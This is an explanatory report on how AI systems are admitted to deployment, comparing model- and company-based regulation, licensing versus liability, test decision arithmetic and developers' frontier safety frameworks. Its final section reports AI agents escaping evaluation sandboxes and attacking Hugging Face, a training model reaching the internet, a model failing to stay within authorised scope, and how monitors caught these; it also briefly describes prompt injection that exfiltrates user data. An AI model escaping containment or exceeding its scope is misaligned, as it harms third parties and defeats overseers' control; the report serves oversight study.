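# Criteria for admitting AI systems to deployment, shared infrastructure and institutions

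## What does it mean to admit an AI system, and who decides?

Admission is the decision to let an AI system be deployed, use shared infrastructure or enter an institution. An admission rule sets the conditions, and the person or body that applies the rule is the gatekeeper. Governments get the most attention as gatekeepers, but companies, hospitals, website operators, volunteer projects and courts also decide whether to admit AI systems, often under rules written with only humans in mind.

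Admitting an AI system can refer to three different decisions. Release for use means that a developer publishes a model or sells a product and a buyer puts it to work. Connection to shared infrastructure means permission to act on something that other people also depend on, such as a website, a stock market or a public road. Admission to a role means letting a system do some of what an institution's members or officers do, such as filing papers in a court. Permission of one kind does not include the others. For example, anyone may buy a chatbot, but the purchase does not give the chatbot access to a stock exchange.

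### Models, products, agents and deployers

A model is a trained network, a very large set of numbers (called parameters or weights) that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. The European Union's AI Act, the 2024 regulation on the sale and use of AI in the bloc, treats models as components. According to the European Commission's published answers on the Act, a model becomes an "AI system" only once someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. An AI system in this sense is roughly what most people mean by a product.

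Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, defines an AI agent as a system that takes fairly general instructions, makes a plan and carries it out with tools, for example by sending an email or executing a contract. European law has no separate category for agents, and the Commission's preliminary view is that the rules for AI systems and models already cover them. The deployer is the organisation that uses a system and is responsible for that use. It is often not the provider, which is the EU AI Act's term for whoever markets the system under its own name.

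The unit of admission is the thing that a rule lets in or keeps out: a model, a product, a running agent or the company responsible. The choice matters because a rule on models does not cover tools that somebody adds later, while a rule on companies covers every model they make. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes how much can change after a developer has finished with a model. Operators can use more computing power on each answer. Engineers can wrap the model in software and tools (known as scaffolding) or combine it with assets that the developer never had, such as classified data. The paper's best example is Big Sleep, in which Google joined a language model to a code browser and a debugger. It became the first agent of its type to find a zero-day, a previously unknown security flaw. A gatekeeper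 who had tested only the language model might have had little warning of this ability.

Most of these writers work at Google DeepMind, which has an interest in what regulators choose to regulate. They concede that Big Sleep and similar systems ran on models at or near the frontier (the highest level of general capability at the time), so the model still limits what scaffolding can do.

### Regulating the model or regulating the company

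One argument for the model is that training compute, the amount of arithmetic that goes into training, closely tracks ability among AI models of the same type. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from a policy centre at Georgetown University, adds that regulators can define, measure and verify compute fairly easily, and that a high threshold automatically spares small developers, since the largest training runs cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Caputo (2025) notes that regulators could also roughly predict the next advance by watching which companies were gathering the resources for a large run.

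In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill covering models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. An amendment added a floor of $100 million in computing costs. The governor vetoed the bill that September. In the same month OpenAI released o1, a model that improves its answers by working longer on each question, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. The smaller model outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding, but the bill would almost certainly not have covered it.

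Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, base much of their case for regulating companies on that episode. They also doubt that compute is as easy to define as its supporters think. It is unclear whether to count failed training runs or the computing used to generate artificial training data. Developers also adjust their models constantly, so it is unclear when a modified model becomes a new one that needs fresh admission. A rule that applied only to models with proven dangerous abilities would be worse still, because it would give developers a reason not to look for those abilities. Some risks also don't come from any single model. A company might let a foreign state steal a valuable algorithm. It might also have a highly capable agent that knows nothing about biological weapons and a weak model that does, which could be dangerous in combination.

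Their alternative is to supervise any developer whose annual spending on advanced AI research exceeds a threshold, for example $1 billion. They compare AI companies with banks, which regulators supervise as institutions because a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product dangerous overnight. Regulators approve drugs one by one because what a maker does after a drug leaves the factory does not usually make that drug riskier.

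Ball and Ramakrishnan consider two objections. The first is that companies could split their spending among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold, but courts and regulators already have tests for common control, and with so few firms at the frontier, such splitting would be easy to spot. The second is that dangerous abilities may spread to people who spend far less than the threshold, and they admit they have no very good answer to this. Goemans and colleagues see the same gap with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, and they worry that requiring companies to hold licenses would protect incumbents.

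The case for choosing which developers to supervise by company rather than by model is stronger, because annual spending changes slowly and an auditor can check it. Lawmakers can make a model threshold more adaptable. The EU AI Act, as the Center for Data Innovation points out, defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and it also lets the Commission amend its thresholds. But somebody has to keep updating a measure that tracks ability less and less well. The company approach does not cover a small firm that builds an agent on another developer's published weights. A rule that applies to the underlying model before publication provides the last chance to examine it while one party still controls it.

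Lawmakers can combine these approaches. Ball and Ramakrishnan would accept, as an interim step, a law that is triggered by a large model but governs the whole company. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists four possible bases for a threshold (the developer, the cost, the model and its impact) and recommends starting from the purpose of the rule. Lawmakers can also regulate particular uses, as the European Act mainly does for products, but this has problems too. Ball and Ramakrishnan calculate that a Texas bill of 2025 could have required an employer to write an impact assessment before advertising a job on social media.

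### The parts of an admission rule

An admission rule has seven parts, even if whoever wrote it didn't consider them all: the unit, the criterion it must meet, the evidence that counts, the gatekeeper, the default if nobody decides, revocation, and appeal. The EU AI Act's *Article 60*, read with its companion provision, specifies all seven for trials of high-risk AI systems in real conditions before they go on sale. "High-risk" is the Act's label for systems in sensitive uses such as hiring or policing.

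Under the EU AI Act, approval to test an AI system covers one planned trial. The market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product rules, decides mainly on the basis of a written plan of the trial's aims, methods, place, participants and length. Among other criteria, the provider must have a legal presence in the EU, and the trial is limited to six months, which the provider can extend by another six. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the trial counts as approved, except in countries that do not recognise tacit approval, where the provider must wait for explicit approval. *Article 76* allows the authority to suspend or end a trial, but requires it to give its grounds and explain how the provider can challenge them.

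The American review of unreleased models looks very different on the same checklist. Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, directed a group led by the National Security Agency to draw up a framework under which developers give the government access to a model for up to thirty days before release. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) thinks such review is reasonable in principle but found no published criteria or defined timelines. She argues that security does not require that much secrecy. For example, export-control rules for encryption published the key lengths that brought a product under control, while the methods of assessment stayed classified.

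It also matters who chooses the auditors. A November 2026 report to California's governor recommended that the state license independent auditors and consider assigning them to AI companies, which now hire their own. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* quotes a staff member at METR, a nonprofit that tests models, who told state senators that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies. The report to the governor also proposed emergency shutdown orders that would take effect immediately, before any court challenge, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, though none of these proposals is law yet.

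### Licence, registration, notification and voluntary review

Officials and journalists use these words loosely, so a more reliable way to tell the forms apart is to ask what happens if the developer does nothing, and then if the gatekeeper does nothing.

| Form | If the developer does nothing | If the gatekeeper does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Release is illegal | Release stays illegal until a decision comes |
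| Registration | The system stays off the register, and supplying it is illegal | A complete filing is normally enough |
| Notification | Release can go ahead, but the developer has broken a duty to report | Release goes ahead |
| Voluntary review | No legal consequence | Release goes ahead |

Aviation and nuclear power use licensing. A reactor's builder needs one permission to construct it and another to operate it, and *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) considers requiring similar permissions before AI developers train a model, publish its weights or give outside programmers access. President Biden's 2023 order on AI was closer to notification. Until its repeal in January 2025, developers had to tell the government when they trained a model above a set size and share certain safety-test results, but they did not need the government's approval.

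Hadfield, one of the outside experts on the California report, proposes a registry for frontier models. At first, developers would only have to disclose, in confidence, a model's size, training data, tests and known risks, with no standard to meet. A business that bought an unregistered model would face a penalty, much as an employer does for failing to check a worker's permit. Suspending a registration, which Hadfield calls an "off-switch", would therefore quickly cut off a model's market.

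The formal label of an admission rule can hide what happens by default. A European trial needs approval, but where a month of silence counts as approval, the requirement works like a notification with a waiting period. The American review is voluntary, but while it was taking shape, the government used an export-control order to shut down the frontier models of Anthropic, a leading developer, for nineteen days. De Mooy suspects that companies cooperate because resistance looks worse, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system.

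### Conduct and kind

A conduct-based rule judges an individual system by what it does or how it performs in tests. For example, a website might cut off any visitor that makes more than a hundred requests a minute. A kind-based rule depends on the class to which a system belongs. If the same website lets only humans open accounts, an AI agent can't open one however well it behaves.

Many real rules fall in between. SB 1047's compute threshold picked out a class of models, but its supporters defended it as a rough proxy for dangerous abilities that nobody could yet measure well. The European Act sorts products by intended use and then requires evidence about the individual product. *Beyond Tools and Persons* (2026) criticises the Act for focusing on what a system does and neglecting what it is. It objects that a robot that comforts a grieving child and a program that recommends videos are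 both in the "limited risk" tier. That criticism is fair, but it supports finer categories with rules suited to each, and a gatekeeper could accept all of it without excluding any category.

### One agent at three gates

Suppose a small software firm downloads an open-weight model, trains it a little further on billing correspondence, gives it a web browser and sells it as Tally, an agent for recovering unpaid bills.

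A hospital considers buying Tally. Its purchasing office decides, and wants to know whether Tally works on the hospital's own accounts without exposing patient records, and who pays if it goes wrong. The office assesses the whole product, including the firm's promise of support. It can run a trial on old bills and write terms into the contract. It cannot do much about the underlying model because, as Ball and Ramakrishnan observe, users have little ability to detect dangerous traits that arose in training. In Europe, the hospital would become the deployer and the software firm the provider. If the use counted as high-risk, a substantial modification (swapping the underlying model might well be one) could require a new conformity assessment, in which the provider shows that the product meets legal requirements.

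Tally then logs in to an insurer's website to see which bills the insurer has paid. The site's operator asks whose login this is, whether the hospital authorised a program to use it, and whether the program will overload the site or stray into other customers' records. Tally's skill at accounts is irrelevant to the operator, who is deciding whether to admit a running agent for one session and judges it by its credentials and behaviour. An operator with a humans-only rule would turn Tally away whatever the results of the hospital's trial.

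One insurer refuses to pay, so Tally drafts a claim and submits it to a court. The clerk asks who is suing. Hadfield explains that people must ordinarily sue in their real names, and that a business can sue or be sued because it has registered a name and an address where opponents can serve legal papers. The hospital has both, so it can be the claimant, though the court's rules may not let a program prepare or submit the papers. Tally can't be the claimant, however well it drafts the claim. Hadfield sees a reasonable chance that the law will eventually let agents sue and be sued in their own names, as it did with corporations, and she argues that this would need a public register linking each agent to its assets and obligations.

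If researchers find a serious flaw in the open-weight model, the hospital can cancel its contract, the website operator can block the login and the court can refuse further filings, but none of these steps stops the model from being used elsewhere. The developer that published the weights cannot recall the copies. Hadfield's register would come closest to a general remedy because it gives buyers the duty to check, though she leaves open whether that duty should extend to a business that downloads an open-weight model for internal work.

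## Why check a system before admission instead of punishing harm afterwards?

The law usually lets people act and makes them pay if they injure someone. Under this approach, a developer could release a model without a review or licence and face lawsuits if it caused damage. Anyone who proposes an admission rule therefore has to show that the system might do some particular harm and that the threat of paying for it later would not be enough to prevent it.

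### The grounds for refusing a system

Gatekeepers can give eight main reasons for keeping an AI system out, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

| Ground | Evidence that would establish it |
|---|---|
| Dangerous capability | Trials in which the system, or people using it, carry out harmful tasks that they could not manage with existing tools |
| Unreliability | Error rates on the intended task in realistic conditions, set beside those of the people or software it would replace |
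| No accountable person | A search that turns up nobody who has accepted responsibility for the system, whom victims could reach and who could pay |
| Insecurity or hostile origin | For insecurity, a successful attack on the system. For hostile origin, signs that a hostile government controls the developer and has a way to use that control, such as software updates |
| Burden on a shared resource | Measurements of the traffic, money or volunteer time that such systems consume, against what the resource can bear |
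| Harm to competition | Market data showing that admission would let one company shut out its rivals |
| Objectionable values | A standard that predates the case, and repeated answers to neutral questions that breach it |
| Only a human may hold the role | An account of what the role is for, and reasons why a competent machine could not serve that purpose |

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) would call a capability dangerous only if access to the model significantly raises the risk of harm above what it would be with existing tools alone. The paper cites an experiment in which researchers asked a drug-discovery system for the most toxic molecules it could find, and it produced more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. That is alarming, but the list doesn't show that anyone could make the new molecules, or that a competent chemist needed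 the help.

Insecurity and hostile origin both concern outsiders gaining control, but a product can have either problem without the other. An attacker can hide instructions in an email that make an AI assistant send out the user's private data when it reads them. This could work on an assistant from any country, so the developer's nationality is poor evidence of whether the assistant is vulnerable. Passing a security test today also doesn't show whether a government could order the developer to tamper with next month's update.

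The last two grounds in the table depend on more than measurement. A gatekeeper who objects to a model's values has to say which values are acceptable, and a government that does so may be restricting speech. *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, warns that the US government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits, which endangers constitutionally protected expression. As for human-only roles, someone who believes that a defendant is owed a decision by another person would still object to a program judging cases, even if tests showed that it wrote better judgments than judges do.

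### Shavell's comparison of lawsuits and regulation

Most of the other harms could end up in court instead. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983, published in a law journal in 1984), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, asked when lawsuits control risk better than safety rules do. His answer depends on four things: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each method costs to run.

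In *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (2002), Shavell seeks the lowest total of harm and money spent on preventing it. In one example, an accident would cost 100. If the injurer takes no care, the chance of an accident is 15%, so the expected loss is 15. Moderate care costs 3 and cuts the chance to 10%, for a total of 13. High care costs 6 and cuts it to 8%, for a total of 14. Moderate care is best, even though high care is safer. If the law makes injurers pay for all the harm they cause, they will choose moderate care out of self-interest, and no official has to work out the right amount.

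Liability stops working if the injurer can't pay. Suppose the firm in the example has only 40 to lose. Taking no care now costs it 6 on average (15% of 40), moderate care costs 7 and high care 9.2, so it takes no care. Economists call such a firm "judgment-proof". A good chance of not being sued has the same effect. If victims sue only half the time, a firm that could pay the full 100 expects to pay 7.5 with no care and 8 with moderate care.

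*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell's mathematical companion paper, puts both problems into one expression. The firm chooses its spending on care, x, to minimise

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

where p(x) is the chance of an accident at that level of care, q the chance that victims sue, h the harm and y the firm's assets. Society wants it to minimise x + p(x) × h. The two match only if victims always sue and the firm can always pay.

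Regulation has a different weakness. In Shavell's model the regulator can't tell how risky each firm is, so it sets one standard based on the average risk, which is too strict for safe firms and too lax for dangerous ones.

### A frontier model and a customer-service agent

Consider a retailer whose AI agent answers complaints and issues refunds, and a developer about to release a new frontier model.

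The retailer knows far more than a regulator about its own refunds and what a mistake costs, which favours liability. The frontier developer also knows its model better than any official, but may not know the risk. Anderljung and colleagues quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying a company has to deploy a model to a million people to discover some of the things it can do. The government may also have information the developer lacks, such as classified intelligence about weapons programmes. *Certified Safe* (2024), which sets out a scheme for approving frontier models, argues that AI's possible harms are so unpredictable that liability probably won't make developers take full account of them.

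But harms that developers can't foresee may also surprise a regulator. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that prior checks in general cannot reliably anticipate harms that appear only in real use. If neither developers nor regulators can foresee a harm, the case is stronger for compulsory testing, which produces new information, than for letting an official decide on what is already known.

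The two cases differ more clearly in whether the responsible company can pay for the harm. A retailer can usually afford to correct a wrong refund or compensate a customer. Frontier developers are rich too. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, puts Anthropic's value when it sold shares to the public at about $1.5 trillion. That would cover most harms but not the worst ones. Market value is also not cash, and much of it could vanish after a disaster. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* observes that liability insurance, bonds and compensation funds work only if someone can pay for the harm afterwards, and no one can pay for a catastrophe.

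Compulsory insurance can help with the range in between. The law has to require it because a judgment-proof firm has no reason to buy cover against claims it will never pay. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that premiums make the firm pay for expected losses gradually, before any accident. The paper reports good evidence from environmental law that firms with too few assets at stake take too little care, and that insurance mandates can reduce this problem. However, insurers can also become judgment-proof, and there have been few frontier AI disasters on which to base premiums.

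The retailer and the frontier developer differ less in their chance of escaping a lawsuit. The retailer's customers know whom to blame, but few will sue over a $30 refund. Shavell notes in *Liability for Accidents* (2008) that this can leave a firm with no reason to take even very cheap precautions. Consumer regulators can step in without approving each agent beforehand. If a hospital loses its records to a hacker who used a frontier model, it may never learn which model wrote the malicious code, and the developer will blame the hacker. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) compares AI harms to those in privacy and public health, which can stay hidden for a long time.

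Courts could raise damages to make up for harms that never lead to a successful lawsuit. If victims succeed only one time in four, courts following Shavell's formula would charge four times the harm. That works for moderate harms, but it makes damages for large harms even harder for developers to pay. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* discusses another option, which is to presume that an AI system was defective unless its developer proves otherwise.

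Lawsuits cost nothing to administer until something goes wrong, while a regulator has to inspect safe and unsafe systems alike. But lawsuits are expensive when they do happen. Shavell cites estimates that the legal system spends a dollar or more for each dollar that reaches a victim. Still, it would make little sense for officials to approve thousands of customer-service agents that mostly cause small losses. There are far fewer frontier models, and reviewing them is cheap compared with building them. *Check Before Launch*, Sexton's 2026 memo for the think tank Third Way, calls for at least $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's model-testing body, which has $15 million. Even $100 million is comparable to the cost of one big training run.

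Liability, backed by ordinary consumer law, should be the main safeguard for the customer-service agent. The case for checking the frontier model before admission is strong for catastrophic misuse and loss of control, but much weaker for everyday mistakes. In Shavell's model, unless the threat of a lawsuit is very weak, the best policy combines liability with a lower safety standard than the regulator would set without liability, because firms that pose unusual risks will do more than the minimum to avoid paying damages. A review of frontier models could therefore concentrate on the few harms that courts handle worst.

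### What a test adds

A gatekeeper who has to admit or refuse a system can make two mistakes. Let p be the chance that the system is unsafe, H the harm of admitting an unsafe one, and B the benefit lost by refusing a safe one. Admitting the system has an expected cost of p × H and refusing it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × B, so the gatekeeper should admit it when

p × H < (1 − p) × B

If p is 5%, admission is the better choice as long as H is less than 19 times B.

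Now suppose that the gatekeeper can test first, and the test catches 80% of unsafe systems but wrongly fails 10% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 systems, 50 are unsafe, and the test catches 40 of them and passes 10. Of the 950 safe systems, it passes 855 and fails 95. So 865 systems pass, of which about 1.2% are unsafe. The other 135 fail, and about 70% of those are safe, even though the test is fairly accurate, because there were far more safe systems to begin with.

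Whether the test is worth using depends on how H compares with B. The table gives the total cost of three policies for the same 1,000 systems, in units of B, excluding the price of the test.

| Harm of one unsafe system | Admit all | Refuse all | Admit those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × B | 100 | 950 | 115 |
| 5 × B | 250 | 950 | 145 |
| 30 × B | 1,500 | 950 | 395 |
| 100 × B | 5,000 | 950 | 1,095 |

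The test changes the gatekeeper's decision only when H is between about 2.4 and 86 times B. Below that range, the gatekeeper does better to admit every system without testing. Above it, the gatekeeper should refuse even the systems that pass, because the risk is still too high after a pass.

A retailer's agent probably belongs near the top of the table. A frontier model that could help someone start a pandemic may belong far below the bottom row, and nobody has a well-founded figure for p. A better test, one that caught 99% of unsafe systems, would raise the upper limit from about 86 to 1,710. Whether real tests come near that depends on what developers can measure.

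The gatekeeper can also reduce H by attaching conditions. Anderljung and colleagues propose four levels of treatment, from unrestricted release to no release. In between, a developer might check customers' identities, forbid some uses, or watch a model closely for about a year if its tests were inconclusive. They also want developers to be able to withdraw a model quickly, which is impossible once its weights are public. The same test result can therefore justify refusing to let a developer publish a model's weights but admitting it as a closed model, which outsiders can use only through a service that the developer or a licensed host controls.

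A developer whose system fails will want another test. If the second test has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first's, it will admit about 86 of the 95 safe systems that failed, but also 8 unsafe ones. This is worthwhile only if H is below about 11 times B. Repeating the original test would be worse, because whatever caused an error the first time might well cause it again.

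### The 2023 proposal to license frontier models

*Frontier AI Regulation* was an early, detailed case for licensing. Its 24 authors included several from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and they noted that not all of them endorsed every claim. The paper identified three problems: dangerous abilities can appear without warning, safeguards on a released model can fail, and models spread quickly. In February 2023, for example, Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week users had posted the weights on several public websites.

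The paper recommended safety standards, reporting duties and some means of enforcement, of which licensing was the strongest. A developer would need a government licence to deploy a frontier model widely, and would have to show that it had met the standards to get one. The paper also considered licensing development itself, since thieves can steal a model before release and a company can use one internally without selling it. It pointed out that American builders need a special certificate before they can test an experimental aircraft.

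Anderljung and colleagues did not want to require licences for the models of 2023. They thought the burden would be out of proportion to the risk, and that licensing would be justified only if there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other methods looked inadequate. By August 2026, Sexton thought catastrophic harms were still theoretical but the abilities that could cause them, especially in hacking, were already real. In November, according to Hot Air's summary, Amodei proposed that the government should be able to block both the release and the internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

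### Objections to licensing

Hot Air replies that Amodei wants a regulatory system run by his own associates, and that Anthropic has financial and personal ties to many of the organisations that might do the auditing. These ties would be a good reason to bar particular auditors, though they don't show that any of them has approved an unsafe model. The more general worry about capture doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Regulators may rely on the companies for expertise and come to share their views, and large companies can afford compliance costs that would put a smaller rival out of business.

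Anderljung and colleagues accept that regulation can strengthen incumbents. They suggest subsidies for small developers, a waiting period before officials can take jobs in the industry, and rule-making that includes many interest groups. A size threshold would exempt small developers, and public funding would make private auditors more independent, but neither would give the regulator its own expertise.

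Delay is also a serious drawback of review. Sexton, who favours mandatory review, acknowledges that developers release frontier models every few months while an agency like the Food and Drug Administration can take years to act. In the table's second row, where H is 5 times B, the loss is 145 with testing and 250 with admitting everything. If review took so long that each safe system lost more than about 12% of its benefit, admitting everything would be better. In the third row, safe systems could lose well over half their benefit before review became worse than refusing everything, the next best policy. Deadlines help, and Sexton would also give trusted defenders of critical infrastructure access before the public.

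Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks who would know enough to set the criteria and decide that a model was safe enough. He prefers to apply existing laws within each industry. A partial answer to his question is to fund more expertise. Sexton would expand CAISI, while Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, want Congress to create a new expert agency to enforce testing and transparency rules.

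Courts also need expertise under a negligence rule, where the injurer pays only if it was careless, because a judge or jury has to decide how much care a frontier developer should have taken. Strict liability avoids that difficulty because the court needs to know only what harm the developer caused. The regulators' ignorance is therefore a better argument for strict liability than for negligence, and it is weaker where the harm would be too large for the developer to pay for.

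Licensing also gives officials discretion that they could abuse, as Londono fears. Sexton answers that the White House already has an informal veto, and that its export-control order against Anthropic followed another company's report of a way around the models' safeguards, not a systematic evaluation. A published standard would at least let a developer show that officials had treated it differently from its competitors.

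*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a system without government licences. Developers could choose private oversight and in return get protection from injury lawsuits over what their users do with a model. That would attract companies, but it removes the threat of those lawsuits, which is one of the two methods that Shavell's model usually combines. The loss might be small for misuse that victims can rarely trace to a developer, but it would be larger where they could trace it and the developer could pay. The paper allows for narrower protection that covers only incidents below some limit, such as $500 million in property damage. Developers could then still be sued over the largest incidents, but they are least likely to be able to pay for those.

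## When do developers hold back their own models, and on what evidence?

The developer of a frontier model is its first gatekeeper, and usually its only one until outsiders get access. Many large developers have published frontier safety frameworks, which set out the rules they intend to follow. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Companies wrote these frameworks voluntarily, though lawmakers in California, New York and the EU later drew on them.

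### From a test result to a release decision

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, is a good example of how a framework operates.

Developers start by setting capability thresholds, which describe in advance the abilities that would make a model dangerous. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, while one at the Critical level could open new routes. A model reaches the Critical level for hacking if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target given only a general goal.

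On 7 August, after a few days of internal tests, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capabilities. Without waiting for proof, it paused all work with Astra that didn't meet tighter security rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence that followed. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks on known flaws. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent ones in V8, the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then directed Astra at a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it broke into both.

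OpenAI can release a model rated Critical, but it must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, both during development and after release. It planned for malicious users by training Astra to refuse harmful requests, screening conversations with automatic filters and restricting access to the strongest functions. It also planned for the model doing damage on its own initiative, by training it to stay within its authorised task and adding monitors that can halt suspicious activity.

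The last step is sign-off. A group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards and can recommend approval, more tests or stronger protection. OpenAI's leadership makes the decision, and a committee of the board oversees it. On 1 September the company announced that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient, and began the release two days later.

The test result determined how strong the safeguards had to be. Whether they were strong enough was a judgement, and the framework offers few criteria for checking it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 version, says it is very unclear what level of assurance against misuse would be enough.

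### How the three frameworks differ

Anthropic has moved away from judging each model separately. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect in July, requires a Risk Report every three to six months that covers all the company's public models and the riskiest of its internal ones. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish a separate analysis. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report and make the decisions that depend on it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission.

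Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, version 3.1 of April 2026, uses Critical Capability Levels. The summary *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3 for AI Risks* lists harmful manipulation among the areas they cover, which the other two companies' thresholds do not include. The 2026 update added lower "tracked" levels, which trigger a proportionate assessment before a model reaches a critical level, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, reports in *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework* that an internal governance body must approve a documented safety case before any broad release.

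| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers with a threshold | Biological and chemical weapons; hacking; AI self-improvement | Known and novel chemical or biological weapons; sabotage by AI; automated research | Weapons of mass destruction; hacking; manipulation; AI research; misalignment |
| Main document behind a decision | Assessment of the model and its safeguards | Periodic Risk Report, with updates for much stronger models | Safety case |
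| Who decides | Leadership, on the advisory group's recommendation | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Internal governance body |
| Role of the board | A committee oversees | Receives the decision; must approve if the case leans heavily on rivals' risks | No fixed role in ConductAtlas' summary |

Anthropic's policy has no threshold for hacking, so the ability that led OpenAI to rate Astra Critical would not, on its own, cross any threshold in it. The policy's threshold for automated research is very high. A model reaches it only if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. An earlier version of the policy also had a lower threshold, for a model that could do an entry-level researcher's work. Version 3.4 has no such threshold, although its threshold for sabotage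 covers part of the same concern.

A company can hold back a model that has crossed no threshold. Anthropic (2026) confirmed in April, on its page of policy updates, that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit. Companies have also left themselves room to be less strict. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model.

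### What developers held back in 2026

Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview early in the year, well before a government order took its successor, Mythos 5, offline. Dario Amodei later cited the delay as one of several decisions in which Anthropic had put safety first. In the October 2026 newsletter post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi agrees that these decisions were costly, but thinks that in several cases other considerations forced the company to make them.

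The incident that led to the most change at OpenAI involved an unreleased model. In July the company was testing its agents' hacking skills with an evaluation called ExploitGym. The agents were supposed to stay in sandboxes, computing environments closed off from outside systems, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, the nonprofit tester, investigated in August and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. A review just before release would have come too late, because the decision that mattered was the earlier one to let the agents run with those tools and that level of isolation.

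OpenAI responded with a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for the models it meant to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI required stronger sandboxes and extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involved tools, for models at least as capable as Sol. Before the incident, it had monitored only the work it considered riskiest. If monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers.

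OpenAI then replayed the records of the July incident through the new monitors. The monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before the original breach of Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This was encouraging, but the engineers who built the monitors already knew what the attack looked like. A better test came on 20 September, when the isolation failed again. A model in training found a mistake in the network settings and reached the internet. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began looking at the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report.

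OpenAI released Astra between these two incidents, with limits. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the standard version refuses advanced hacking tasks, including writing a demonstration that a flaw is exploitable. A small group of testers got fuller access, and other defenders were to get it later. In Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that the limits will also block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to repair their own systems. In November it released a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, only to vetted customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers had used it to find 81 serious unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, which gives some idea of what defenders lose when a developer withholds such a model.

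OpenAI was stricter with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had shelved the model because it didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, confirms that the company is holding the model back until it meets the company's safety standards. It also describes a safety review at each stage, from research to employee use to public release, and a ban on live internet access during frontier training.

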